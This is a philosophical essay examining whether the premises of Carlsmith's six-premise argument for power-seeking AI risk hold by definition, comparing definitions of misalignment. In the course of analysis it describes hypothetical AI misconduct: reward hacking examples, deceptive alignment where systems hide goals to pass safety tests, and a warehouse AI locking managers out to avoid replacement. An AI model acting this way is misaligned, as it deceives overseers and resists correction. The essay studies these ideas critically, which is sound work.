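# Are the premises of the power-seeking AI risk argument true by definition?

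## The six-premise argument and the charge against it

The argument from power-seeking is one of the main reasons people give for thinking that artificial intelligence could do permanent, catastrophic harm to humanity. According to the argument, developers will build very capable AI systems that pursue objectives, and some of those objectives will be faulty, so the systems will do things their designers never intended. Power (money, computing hardware, influence over people, even staying switched on) helps with nearly any objective, so some of these systems will try to get power and keep it. If enough of them succeed, humans will end up with none. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom published early versions of the idea in 2008 and 2012. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the argument's leading defences fall short, but he reports wide agreement that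 it is one of the two most central arguments for existential risk from AI.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a leading version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. He splits the argument into six premises and assigns a probability to each. Critics object that some of these premises are true only because of what Carlsmith, or his reader, means by words like "misaligned", "power" and "catastrophe". That would be a problem for an argument that is supposed to forecast what will happen in the world.

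Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking because he thinks it separates this danger from ordinary technological accidents. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to contain and clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A system that seeks power would work against the people trying to stop it, possibly with more skill than they have. An AI system that causes harm without seeking power is limited to the power it already has and won't resist attempts to correct it.

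### The six premises

Carlsmith's claims are about APS systems, his term for systems that combine Advanced capability, agentic Planning and Strategic awareness.

Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world to whoever does them very well. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system doesn't have to be better than people at everything, and it can consist of many smaller systems working together. Agentic planning means that the system makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. A thermostat doesn't do this, and neither does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it produces the plan to promote some objective. Strategic awareness means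 that the system's model of the world represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as a planner, but its model covers only the game, so it has no strategic awareness.

None of these properties is itself a tendency to seek power. Carlsmith also set the capability bar low on purpose. He wanted a condition that a system must meet before it is worth worrying about, and he doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. So some APS systems might not be very threatening, even in large numbers.

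The table lists the six premises, which all concern the period up to 2070. It also gives Carlsmith's credence in each premise (his subjective probability that it is true) and the product of the credences down to that row. The last premise mentions an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines as an event that destroys or drastically reduces humanity's long-term potential.

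| | Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | APS systems that would not, on any input they would meet if deployed, seek to gain or keep power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives will be much harder to build than APS systems that would do this but are still at least superficially attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
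| 4 | Some APS systems, once deployed, will meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways (causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage between them), because of problems with their objectives. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | Added together, some of this power-seeking will scale up until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | This disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

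Each premise after the first is conditional on all the premises before it. The 40% beside premise 3 is therefore not Carlsmith's probability for premise 3 taken alone. It is his probability for premise 3 *supposing* that APS systems are feasible and that the incentives to build them are strong. Written out, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

P(1 to 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1 to 3) × P(5 | 1 to 4) × P(6 | 1 to 5)

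This is the ordinary rule for the probability that several things are all true. It works even when the premises depend heavily on one another, provided that each number is the probability of its premise assuming the earlier ones are true. With Carlsmith's figures, the product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%.

He was unsure of that number. His low-end and high-end guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% partly with his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022, he added a note putting his overall estimate above 10%. He revised only the total, so the six credences in the table still multiply to his old estimate.

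His reasons for doubt show that he took these premises as claims about events that might or might not happen, whatever anyone means by "incentive" or "disempower". He gave premise 2 a 20% chance of being false, mainly because collections of specialised systems, none of them planning strategically, might do most of the useful work. On premise 5, he points out that $1 trillion of damage is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, which is terrible but still very far from humanity losing control of its future.

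Other writers have shortened or reworded the list, sometimes in ways that matter. Thorstad keeps six premises but states them without the conditions, as he acknowledges in a footnote. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024), a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, organises the case around four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that might lead to catastrophe, and why anyone would deploy such systems. A table in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with reworded claims, with a note that the two sets are not identical. One of the reworded claims is that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. This version omits Carlsmith's threshold of a trillion dollars of damage. Without the threshold, the claim is far easier to satisfy, and someone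 could define "misaligned" in a way that makes it true automatically. A definition that covers only seeking power could not guarantee a trillion dollars of damage. So it makes little sense to ask whether "the power-seeking premise" is true by definition without specifying its wording.

### What "true by definition" means

*Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) uses the example "No bachelor is married". No survey could overturn this sentence, because anyone who claimed to have found a married bachelor would have misunderstood the word. Replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man" gives "No unmarried man is married", which is true by logic alone. Philosophers call sentences like these analytic. "No bachelor on this street owns a piano", by contrast, is an empirical claim. It could be false even if everyone agrees on what its words mean, so it needs evidence about the world.

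To tell them apart, one can try to describe a detailed, coherent case in which the sentence is false, without changing what any of the words mean. This is easy in the piano example, since a bachelor at number twelve could have an old upright in his hall, but a story about a married bachelor contradicts itself immediately.

The same test shows that premise 5 is an empirical claim. Because the premise is conditional, a story in which it is false has to keep premises 1 to 4 true. In one such story, companies have built and deployed APS systems, and some of these systems have stolen money, taken over infrastructure and done more than $1 trillion of damage. Governments then ban the worst products, manufacturers recall others, engineers fix what they can, and people remain in charge. This story is coherent, and Carlsmith himself describes escalating failures that humans contain and correct, including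 a scenario where frightening incidents lead to globally coordinated bans. Premise 5 would still be an empirical claim if its probability were 99%. By contrast, "every APS system makes plans" is true by definition, because a system that never plans would not count as an APS system.

The test has two weaknesses. Failing to think of a counter-case doesn't prove that there isn't one, and we may produce a false counter-case by changing a word's meaning without noticing. For example, a married bachelor of arts is no exception to the rule that bachelors are unmarried, because "bachelor" has a different meaning there (Quine brings up the phrase when he discusses swapping synonyms). The mistake is much harder to spot with a word like "power", which can mean control over a country or merely the ability to get something done.

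Carlsmith's credences offer a second check. If a premise followed from the earlier ones purely by definition, its conditional probability would be 100%, and including it wouldn't change the total. He gives none of his premises 100%. The highest is premise 6, at 95%, and he remarks that he hasn't thought about that one very much. This shows that he didn't intend any of the six to follow from his definitions alone, though the critics could still be right, since an author can misjudge his own premises. If they are right about a premise, the doubt he recorded there belongs elsewhere in the argument.

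Quine used the bachelor sentence to attack the whole distinction. He argued that nobody had explained what makes two expressions synonymous without already relying on the idea of analytic truth. Dictionaries don't help, in his view, because lexicographers only report how people already use words. Philosophers also rely on established usage when they sharpen an existing word for some purpose, which Rudolf Carnap called explication. Nearly four decades later, Lycan judged in *Definition in a Quinean World* that Quine's rejection still prevailed, in that philosophers had either joined him or quietly stopped claiming that things were analytic.

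But Quine allowed an exception for new expressions introduced purely as abbreviations. Such an expression means the same as the longer one because the writer created it for that purpose, and Quine calls this a "really transparent case of synonymy created by definition". "APS system" is an abbreviation of this sort, and so is "practically PS-aligned", Carlsmith's label for a system that shows no misaligned power-seeking on any input it will in fact receive. A reader who shares all of Quine's doubts about the bachelor example can still accept that some sentences about APS systems are true by stipulation.

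Carlsmith's other terms are less clear-cut. "Misaligned" already had rival definitions when he narrowed it to unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives rather than its competence. That is closer to explication than to abbreviation, and he concedes that he has no rigorous account of which failures to blame on objectives. He defines "power" only loosely, as roughly anything that many different agents would find useful for many different goals. When a critic says that a step involving one of these words is true by definition, it is fair to ask whether the definition is Carlsmith's or the critic's own.

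### Shifting the burden and hiding it

Suppose a man points to a basket of mushrooms and says, "These are poisonous. Poisonous mushrooms harm anyone who eats them. So anyone who eats these will come to harm." If "poisonous" means "harmful to anyone who eats them", his second sentence is true by definition. This isn't a flaw in the argument, but it does mean that the conclusion depends entirely on the first sentence, so the sensible next step is to have the mushrooms tested.

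This is the harmless form of the charge against Carlsmith. A definition settles one step, and the evidential burden (the factual claims that someone who asserts the conclusion has to support) moves openly to another premise. Valid arguments are full of such steps, because an argument is valid when its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true, and the meanings of the words very often guarantee this. Most of mathematics relies on steps that hold by definition, so it is no objection to an argument that one of its steps does.

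Sciences do the same thing as they mature. In his earlier essay *Truth by Convention*, Quine observes that a young science relies on people assuming that they understand one another. As it becomes more rigorous, definitions gradually replace that assumption, and something that once looked like a theory about the world becomes a convention of language. His example is Einstein, who replaced the uncritical notion of two distant events being simultaneous with a definition. Physics did not become empty as a result, because physicists still had to find out which events met the definition.

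The argument's premises cannot all be true by definition if it is to reach its conclusion, because definitions alone cannot establish what will happen by 2070. Thorstad, building on work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, makes a version of this point. He thinks nobody can show that AI systems will seek power in a problematic way without substantive assumptions about what those systems are like and what motivates them. Anyone who makes those assumptions has to defend them.

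The damaging form of the charge is that nobody gives this defence because nobody notices that it is needed. In the mushroom example, the man might spend ten minutes on his middle sentence, explaining why poisonous things are harmful. His listener agrees, feels that the argument is making progress, and forgets about the laboratory. The argument is still valid and no word in it has changed its meaning, but the one claim that needed support has none.

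Something like this can happen with Carlsmith's argument, depending on which version a person reads. The full wording of premise 3 shifts the burden openly, because it includes the explicit claim that the systems that are easier to build *would seek power* on inputs they would meet if deployed. The abstract of the same report can hide the shift, because it reduces the contrast to one between "aligned" and "misaligned" systems. A reader who knows only the abstract may take the premise as a modest admission that engineers make mistakes, accept it, and reach premise 4 without having asked for any evidence that the mistakes would involve power.

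Carlsmith warns of a related danger, that stating an argument in very few premises can hide how many separate things must all be true. An appendix to his report reduces the six premises to three: APS systems become feasible (65%); building ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building superficially attractive ones that would (35%); and the power-seeking systems, once deployed, disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%, but the third premise now combines premises 4, 5 and 6 of the original. Because he prints both versions, readers can check how the premises were combined instead of having to work it out from the 20% figure alone.

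Carlsmith's text gives the critics some support. Explaining why systems with faulty objectives would want power, he writes that power is useful for accomplishing objectives, and that "it is so almost by definition". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) quotes the passage as an example of how power-seeking figures in recent worries about catastrophe. Carlsmith also says that he tried to build certain predictions about power-seeking into his definitions of planning and strategic awareness. These remarks are evidence that the argument rests partly on definitions. They don't show whether he has hidden anything, and he volunteers the second one, which counts in his favour.

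Critics sometimes confuse the hidden burden with equivocation, in which a word changes its meaning partway through an argument. Suppose the man with the basket shows that his mushrooms give some people a mild stomach ache, calls them poisonous for that reason, and concludes that whoever eats them will die, because poisonous mushrooms kill. If "poisonous" only means causing a mild stomach ache, his conclusion doesn't follow, and if it means deadly, he has given no evidence that his mushrooms are poisonous. A hidden burden can in principle be met by producing the missing evidence, but someone who equivocates must choose one meaning and keep to it before anyone can tell what evidence is missing.

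A well-known accusation of this kind in the AI risk literature concerns the word "intelligence". Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bales and colleagues report that Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept that this may be true if intelligence means skill at finding means to an end. Müller and Cannon reply that only a richer sort of intelligence, which includes reflecting on one's own goals, would make AI systems a threat to humanity, and that the thesis is false for this richer sort. If they are right, no single sense of the word both makes the thesis true and makes AI systems a threat. Bales and colleagues disagree, pointing out that people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any transformative self-examination. They also suggest that the power-seeking argument would be better put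 in terms of "supercapability", which means being very good at tasks that are useful for gaining power. Replacing the contested word with a stipulated one and checking whether the argument still goes through is a sound way to deal with a suspected equivocation.

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about "misaligned". He argues that a mild sense of the word makes it easy to believe that developers will deploy misaligned systems, but that the step to human disempowerment needs a much stronger sense. Carlsmith had acknowledged five years earlier that his own reasoning might mislead in several ways, including by conflating weaker and stronger versions of a concept at different points in the argument.

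## Weak and strong definitions of misalignment

Writers on AI risk broadly agree that a system is misaligned if its goals or behaviour are wrong from somebody's point of view. They disagree about whether the term applies to goals or to behaviour, and about whose point of view matters. They also tend not to specify how wrong the goals or behaviour must be, and this omission matters most for the power-seeking argument.

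### Four definitions

Carlsmith defines misalignment as unintended behaviour due to faulty objectives, so the term describes what a system does. Such behaviour is typically competent. For example, a heat-seeking missile can track the wrong target very well. A misaligned system is more like an employee who steals from the company than one who gives a bad presentation.

A lot depends here on "intended", which Carlsmith deliberately leaves vague. AlphaGo's designers didn't foresee its every move, but they did intend it to play well, so a surprising winning move isn't unintended in the relevant sense. A designer might also think it likely that a system will seek power in ways she doesn't want, and deploy it anyway. Carlsmith counts that power-seeking as unintended, and admits that this isn't particularly principled. Sometimes designers have no relevant intention, as when nobody designing a robot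 thought about asteroid impacts. He considered "unwanted" instead but found it too broad, because he might want AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, to help him find love, and its failure to do so would hardly be misalignment.

His definition makes alignment relative to a system's designers, whoever they are, so an aligned system need not reassure anyone else. In one of his examples, Bob wants as many paperclips as possible and builds Fred, who wants the same. As long as Fred keeps trying to maximise paperclips whatever happens, he is fully aligned with Bob, even if his efforts reduce the number of paperclips or kill Bob.

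Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, whose definition Thorstad quotes, call a goal misaligned if it is "undesirable from a human perspective", whatever the AI's designers wanted. Fred's goal is therefore misaligned even if it matches Bob's exactly, because people generally don't want a world full of paperclips. It is unclear which humans count when they disagree, and there is no minimum for how undesirable a goal has to be. Ngo also co-wrote *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann 2022), which gives a stronger definition by equating misaligned goals with "very undesirable" ones.

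Thorstad also quotes the philosopher Leonard Dung, who calls a model aligned if its goals, values or objective function correspond to the ones its designers want it to have, and misaligned otherwise. This definition again refers to the designers, but it concerns the model's goals rather than its behavior, so a model could be misaligned for years without doing anything wrong. How weak the definition is depends on how closely the goals must correspond. If they must match exactly, hardly any system will be aligned.

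In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a system as "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what we want it to do, and misaligned if it isn't. His stereotypical bad case is a system that wants lots of paperclips in the long run while humanity wants human flourishing, but the definition also covers far milder cases.

Carlsmith points out that an intent-aligned system acts on something like a hypothesis about what its user wants, rather than merely happening to want the same things. A system that fetches apples because it thinks the user wants them is intent aligned even if the user wanted oranges. Taken literally, this requirement makes AlphaGo misaligned, because its model of the world covers only a Go board and includes no hypothesis about what anyone wants, though Christiano presumably has more capable systems in mind.

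A system can avoid misaligned behaviour without sharing all of a person's values. Carlsmith thinks it would be strange to require that a house-cleaning robot share them all, since it presumably doesn't need to know its owner's politics or taste in romantic partners. A system could also avoid misaligned behaviour by shutting down or asking someone for guidance whenever it meets a situation its designers didn't plan for.

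### Three test cases

Carlsmith describes a system meant to make money on the stock market that fails because it wrongly predicts whether a share will rise or fall. It was trying to make money, so he calls its behaviour unintended but not misaligned. The system is also not misaligned under the other definitions, at least if it trades because it believes its owners want profit.

Carlsmith discusses a problem with even this case in a footnote, which he credits to Christiano. Suppose the system wrongly believes that a share will rise, so it buys and loses money. Had it been trying to *lose* money, the same false belief would have led it to bet against the share, and its owners would have made a profit. Given what it believes, its owners would prefer it to have the opposite objective. Carlsmith answers that calling the behaviour aligned depends on a common-sense reading of the objectives and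 capabilities we have in mind together. That seems right, but it means his definition relies on judgement even in the example he chose to illustrate it.

Carlsmith gives the example of an electrical-grid system with a real fault in its objectives. The designers want it to supply both town A and town B, but during certain kinds of storm its objectives lead it to supply only town A. Carlsmith calls this misaligned behaviour and says that it may be quite harmful, but that it poses no threat to the entire future, since the system is not described as hacking into extra computers or resisting attempts to take it off the grid.

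The grid system shows the difference between definitions based on goals and definitions based on behaviour. Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned if no physically possible input would make it misbehave in a misaligned way, and practically aligned if no input it will actually receive would do so. If the storms never come, the grid system is practically aligned but not fully aligned. Under Dung's definition, it is misaligned even in good weather, because its objective differs from the one its designers wanted. Ngo and Bales would presumably also call it misaligned, since its goal is undesirable from most human perspectives, though perhaps not from town A's.

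Under Christiano's definition, whether the system is misaligned depends on why it cuts off town B. If it mistakenly thinks its operators want the hospital in town A protected no matter what, it is still aligned, because it is trying to do what they want. If it gives no weight to town B during storms, it is misaligned. An engineer watching the blackout would see the same thing in both cases. It is also unclear whether Carlsmith should treat the hospital mistake as a problem with the system's objectives or with its knowledge. He suggests that, if necessary, we could stop talking about alignment and speak only of unintended behaviour, or of catastrophic behaviour whatever its source.

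Thorstad describes an agent that places slightly too much value on situations in which humans drink green tea, and counts it as misaligned because this goal is undesirable. The agent is also misaligned on Dung's definition if correspondence has to be exact. On Carlsmith's definition, the agent's behaviour is misaligned only when this value changes what it does, for instance if someone asks for coffee and the agent tries to talk them into green tea. If its other values always outweigh this one, it never misbehaves. On Christiano's definition, the answer depends on whether the agent overestimates how much people enjoy green tea or values their drinking it for its own sake.

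So the grid system and the tea agent can both count as misaligned, as can a system plotting to overthrow a government. Except for the version with "very" in it, the definitions require only a mismatch, however small. This is useful for many purposes, since engineers want to know about small mismatches too, but the label alone isn't enough to judge whether to expect a catastrophe.

### The argument from misalignment

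Thorstad thinks that much of the informal case for catastrophic power-seeking comes down to a short argument, which he sets out in order to criticise it. He calls it the argument from misalignment and finds it in Carlsmith, Dung, and Ngo and Bales. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

1. Misaligned Deployment: humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned artificial agents.
2. Misaligned Disempowerment: there are several values that misaligned agents would probably pursue so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.
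3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit (the conclusion): there are several values that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue that far.

"Values" here means things that help with other goals, such as money, computing hardware or staying switched on. The words "if they succeeded" limit the conclusion to what the agents would go after. The argument doesn't show that they would get it, so even a sound version would leave Carlsmith's premise 5 open.

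The conclusion follows only if "misaligned" means the same thing in both premises. On a weak definition, Misaligned Deployment is very easy to accept. Thorstad himself says it wouldn't be surprising if artificial agents were misaligned to some degree. The premise still isn't true by definition, because an agent with flawless goals isn't a contradiction. But developers are in a hurry and can't write down everything people care about, so they will very likely deploy some agents with flawed goals.

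But under the same definition, Misaligned Disempowerment must hold for agents like the tea-lover and the grid system, and there is little reason to believe it does. An agent with decent values and a slight weakness for green tea would hardly accept the end of human self-government to get a little more tea.

Thorstad therefore suggests two much stronger meanings of "misaligned". In *catastrophic underweighting*, an agent treats some kinds of human disempowerment as significantly less bad than it should. In *rapid swamping*, an agent could value some feasible level of success at its goals enough to outweigh how bad it considers human disempowerment.

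He presents them as alternative examples, but they are not equally strong, as a little notation makes clear. Let D be how bad the agent considers human disempowerment to be, and let D* be how bad it ought to consider it. Let G be the value the agent places on the most it could feasibly achieve for its goals. Then:

- catastrophic underweighting means that D is much smaller than D*;
- rapid swamping means that G is greater than D.

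Suppose, using invented numbers, that D* is 1,000,000, D is 100,000 and G is 50. The agent cares about human disempowerment only a tenth as much as it should, which is appalling, but it still wouldn't disempower anyone for the sake of its goals, because G is far less than D. Now suppose that D and D* are both 1,000,000 and G is 2,000,000. This agent gives human disempowerment exactly the weight it deserves, but would still accept it if that were the only way to get what it wants. Underweighting makes an agent less reluctant to disempower humans, but the agent will do so for the sake of its goals only if there is swamping, with G greater than D.

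Even rapid swamping doesn't make Misaligned Disempowerment true by definition. An agent could care so much about proving theorems that it would sacrifice human self-government for them. But if it can prove all the theorems it wants on a rented computer that mathematicians are happy to pay for, it may never have a reason to make that sacrifice. A rapidly swamped agent that leaves people in charge is therefore coherent, so the premise still depends on facts about what the agent's goals require.

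By this point, though, the argument depends mostly on Misaligned Deployment. For that premise to be true, developers would have to ship a wide range of agents that would trade away humanity's control of its future, not just agents with flaws. The fact that engineers make mistakes is not enough to establish this.

### Getting from slight to severe

A defender of the argument can reply that the gap between weak and strong misalignment is narrower than the tea example makes it look, because small flaws could become large ones in a capable enough system. Bales and colleagues suggest that a supercapable system whose motives differ even slightly from ours might resemble the dangerous, wish-granting genies and golems of folklore.

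For the tea agent, "slightly too much value" could mean slightly too much for each cup or slightly too much in total. Suppose the agent gives each cup an excess value of only a thousandth of a unit, and this excess adds up without limit. If the agent could bring about a trillion cups, the excess would total a billion units, far more than a D of 1,000,000. If its enthusiasm for tea levels off after the first few million cups, as most human enthusiasms would much sooner, the excess never outweighs D. So a small error in an agent's values can be catastrophic, but whether it is depends on how those values add up, what else the agent cares about and how much it can do, none of which is part of the definition of misalignment.

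One could try to include them in the definition. Carlsmith mentions a test proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, on which an advanced system should stay aligned, or at least fail safely, even if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. The tea agent with limitless enthusiasm would fail this test. Carlsmith doesn't use it as his definition, partly because he doubts there is a fact about what an omnipotent version of most agents, such as himself, the Coca-Cola company or his mother's dog, would be like. His definition instead depends on how the actual system, with its actual capabilities, responds to possible inputs. Yudkowsky's test would make it easier to show that systems are misaligned, but much harder to show that the misalignment matters, since no company will ever deploy an omnipotent agent.

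The defender can also reply that Thorstad's conclusion is about a *wide range* of intelligent agents, while Carlsmith's premise 4 requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power in high-impact ways. Premise 5 adds their efforts together, so a few severely misaligned systems might be enough, or many moderately greedy ones, none of which would individually have accepted human disempowerment to get what it wanted. Showing that most misaligned agents resemble the tea-lover therefore wouldn't refute Carlsmith's argument. But if only a few systems are severely misaligned, people and other AI systems have a better chance of stopping them, so the defender needs more evidence for premise 5.

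### Evidence for severe misalignment

Researchers usually give three reasons to expect misaligned systems, and Thorstad considers whether any of them makes severe misalignment likely.

The best known is reward misspecification. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a reward signal, and is adjusted to get more reward. It is hard to write down a reward that captures exactly what the designers want. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was supposed to win a boat-racing game but was rewarded for in-game points. It steered in circles, collecting points for as long as it could. Thorstad mentions an agent rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes, which learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but was rewarded for the height of the top of the red brick when it let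 go. It turned the red brick on its end and let it fall.

These results are real but very minor. The catastrophic example, which Thorstad quotes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is imaginary. In it, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours so that it can run enough medical trials.

Thorstad replies that this sort of disaster is plausible if people must give systems their goals as crude, hard-coded instructions, but that language models already understand instructions much better than that. To test the cancer case, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours, it refused and gave moral reasons.

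Thorstad's experiment counts against the genie story, in which a machine causes disaster by taking a request too literally. It is less informative about reward misspecification. He put the faulty goal into a *request*, which the model could interpret using what it knew about people. In reinforcement learning, a faulty reward changes the system itself, whether or not the system would have judged the reward sensible. A model can also understand why something is wrong and still not be motivated to avoid it, as is true of many humans. And one conversation, in which the questioner describes the atrocity in advance and asks for an opinion, is weak evidence of what an agent would do halfway through a long task.

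Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is exactly right. A system learns a goal that produces good behaviour in training but bad behaviour in a new environment. Bales and colleagues describe an agent that learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It also learned to collect shields, which helped against the monsters, and it kept wasting effort on them in places with no monsters. Thorstad describes an agent trained to open chests with keys, which focused on keys and ignored the chests wherever keys were plentiful. A third agent learned to chop down trees as fast as possible, which worked well where trees were abundant, and then deforested its new surroundings.

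The tree-cutter example most resembles the catastrophic scenario, because pursuing a goal that did no harm in training ruined an environment that couldn't withstand it. But it involves only a simple agent in a simulated forest. Thorstad argues that misgeneralisation becomes rarer and narrower as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments, much as it does in humans, and that no existing example shows misgeneralisation close to the degree his opponents' argument requires.

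Thorstad also asked GPT-4o about the key-collecting strategy, which it rejected because the game awards points for opening chests. But GPT-4o's answer assumes the correct goal, and the agent in the experiment went wrong because it had learned a different one. Asking a model which strategy suits the rules of the game doesn't reveal which goal the model would have learned from playing. His broader point about varied training is more persuasive. It predicts that misgeneralisation will decrease as training becomes more varied, which researchers can test.

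The third consideration is that bad goals are hard to detect. Advanced systems are complex and difficult to interpret, and Thorstad accepts that this remains true of current systems despite recent progress. An agent with bad goals may also have reason to hide them, since, as Thorstad notes, announcing a plan to disempower humanity would not help a system carry it out. Bales and colleagues call this danger "deceptive alignment", in which a system appears safe during development and becomes dangerous once deployed.

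How hard severely misaligned systems are to detect affects how many reach the public, but not how many developers create. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 2% of the systems a company trains are severely misaligned, and that harmless systems always pass its safety tests. If the severely misaligned ones pass one time in ten, they make up about 0.2% of the systems that pass. If they hide their goals well enough to pass nine times in ten, the figure is about 1.8%, so the tests have barely reduced their share. But if the company never trains such a system, none will pass, however poor the tests are.

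So good concealment makes it less reassuring that we have never seen a severely misaligned system, but it can't replace evidence that such systems exist or will exist. Appealing to concealment can also be circular. The tea agent has little to hide, because its developers would barely care if they found out. The agents with a strong incentive to deceive are mainly those whose goals people would fight to stop, so assuming that incentive already assumes much of the severe misalignment in question. Thorstad gives no separate answer on detection, and grants that some misspecified or misgeneralised goals may escape notice.

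Ngo and colleagues connect these mechanisms, arguing that artificial general intelligence trained in ways similar to today's most capable models could learn to act deceptively for higher reward, acquire goals that carry over beyond its training, and pursue those goals by seeking power. This is closer to what the strong reading requires, because it gives a reason why a system with bad goals would pursue them at other people's expense. But they argue only that systems could learn this if there is no substantial effort to prevent it.

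The evidence from misspecified rewards and misgeneralised goals makes weak misalignment close to certain. It also makes severe misalignment a serious possibility, since it shows that training can give a system goals nobody chose, but it doesn't show how often those goals would outweigh everything else the system cares about. Better evidence would come from observing how an agent trades off its goal against people's control as the potential gain grows, to find out whether G ever overtakes D. Thorstad's objections don't show that severe misalignment is unlikely, but he claims only that more must be said before anyone should accept the argument, and he is right about that.

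The table shows where each definition leaves the argument. "Deployment" and "disempowerment" stand for the two premises of the argument from misalignment.

| What "misaligned" means | Step that becomes easy | Step that carries the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith: unintended behaviour due to faulty objectives | Deployment, since small lapses count | Disempowerment: the lapses must involve seeking power on a vast scale |
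| Ngo and Bales: goals undesirable from a human perspective | Deployment, since slightly undesirable goals count | Disempowerment: the goals must be bad enough for agents to accept catastrophe |
| Dung: goals that differ from those the designers want | Deployment, if correspondence must be exact | Disempowerment: the difference must be large or become large |
| Christiano: not trying to do what we want | Deployment, since nothing sinister is required | Disempowerment: whatever the system is trying to do instead must lead it to take power from people |
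| Catastrophic underweighting: caring far too little about human disempowerment | Part of disempowerment, since less holds the agent back | Deployment, plus evidence that the agent's goals outweigh the concern it has left |
| Rapid swamping: achievable goals can outweigh human disempowerment | Nearly all of disempowerment | Deployment, plus evidence that taking power would serve the agent's goals better than cooperating |

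## From "practically misaligned" to "seeks power": premises 3 and 4

The electrical-grid system that cuts off town B during storms is misaligned by Carlsmith's definition, but it doesn't count towards premises 3 and 4 because it isn't trying to gain or keep power. For those premises, Carlsmith uses two narrower terms, "fully PS-aligned" and "practically PS-aligned", where PS stands for power-seeking. Because both terms are defined by reference to power-seeking, one step between the two premises is true by definition. Readers who lose track of which step that is can easily doubt the wrong one.

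### Full and practical PS-alignment

"Fully PS-aligned" and "practically PS-aligned" work like "fully aligned" and "practically aligned", except that only misaligned power-seeking counts against a system. Carlsmith defines misaligned power-seeking as active efforts to gain or keep power in ways the designers didn't intend, where problems with the system's objectives cause those efforts. A fully PS-aligned system makes no such efforts on any physically possible input, and a practically PS-aligned system makes none on any input it will actually receive.

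Carlsmith uses "input" to mean information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended, such as a text prompt. Rewriting the system's internals doesn't count, just as a soldier can be loyal even though brain surgery might change his mind. A fully PS-aligned system must not grab power for bad reasons in response to any physically possible input, though it doesn't have to cope with a change in the laws of physics. This enormous range includes Carlsmith's example of a bridge in Indiana being hit in the same millisecond by a nuclear bomb, a ten-kilometre asteroid and a bolt of lightning.

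Suppose an AI system runs a company's warehouse and puts moving boxes ahead of obeying people. If it read an email about plans to replace it, it would lock the managers out of the controls. If nobody ever sends such an email, the system is practically PS-aligned but not fully PS-aligned. If a manager is going to send one next Tuesday, the system is already practically PS-misaligned, though nothing inside it is different. Practical PS-alignment therefore depends on a system's surroundings as well as the system itself. So Carlsmith says designers must both make the system's objectives safe on some set of inputs and keep its inputs within that set.

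The practical standard is stricter than it sounds, because a system fails it with a single lapse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system seeks power on one input in a million and that its lapses are independent. The chance that it handles *n* inputs without a lapse is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^*n*, which is about 37% for a million inputs and about 0.005% for ten million. If the system received ten million inputs in a day, as a popular product might, it would almost certainly count as practically PS-misaligned by the end of that day. Its lapses might also be very minor, since the definition sets no minimum for how much power the system seeks or how much harm it does.

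### The step that holds by definition

In these terms, premise 3 is that it will be much harder to build practically PS-aligned APS systems than practically PS-misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to deploy. Premise 4 is that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways.

To get from one to the other, let R be the set of inputs that a system would receive once deployed. The reasoning goes:

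- A system would be practically PS-misaligned if R contains at least one input on which it would engage in misaligned power-seeking.
- Someone deploys a system of this kind.
- The system therefore receives at least one such input, and seeks power in a way its designers didn't intend, because of problems with its objectives.

The last line follows from the other two by definition, so no experiment could find a practically PS-misaligned system that is deployed but never seeks power.

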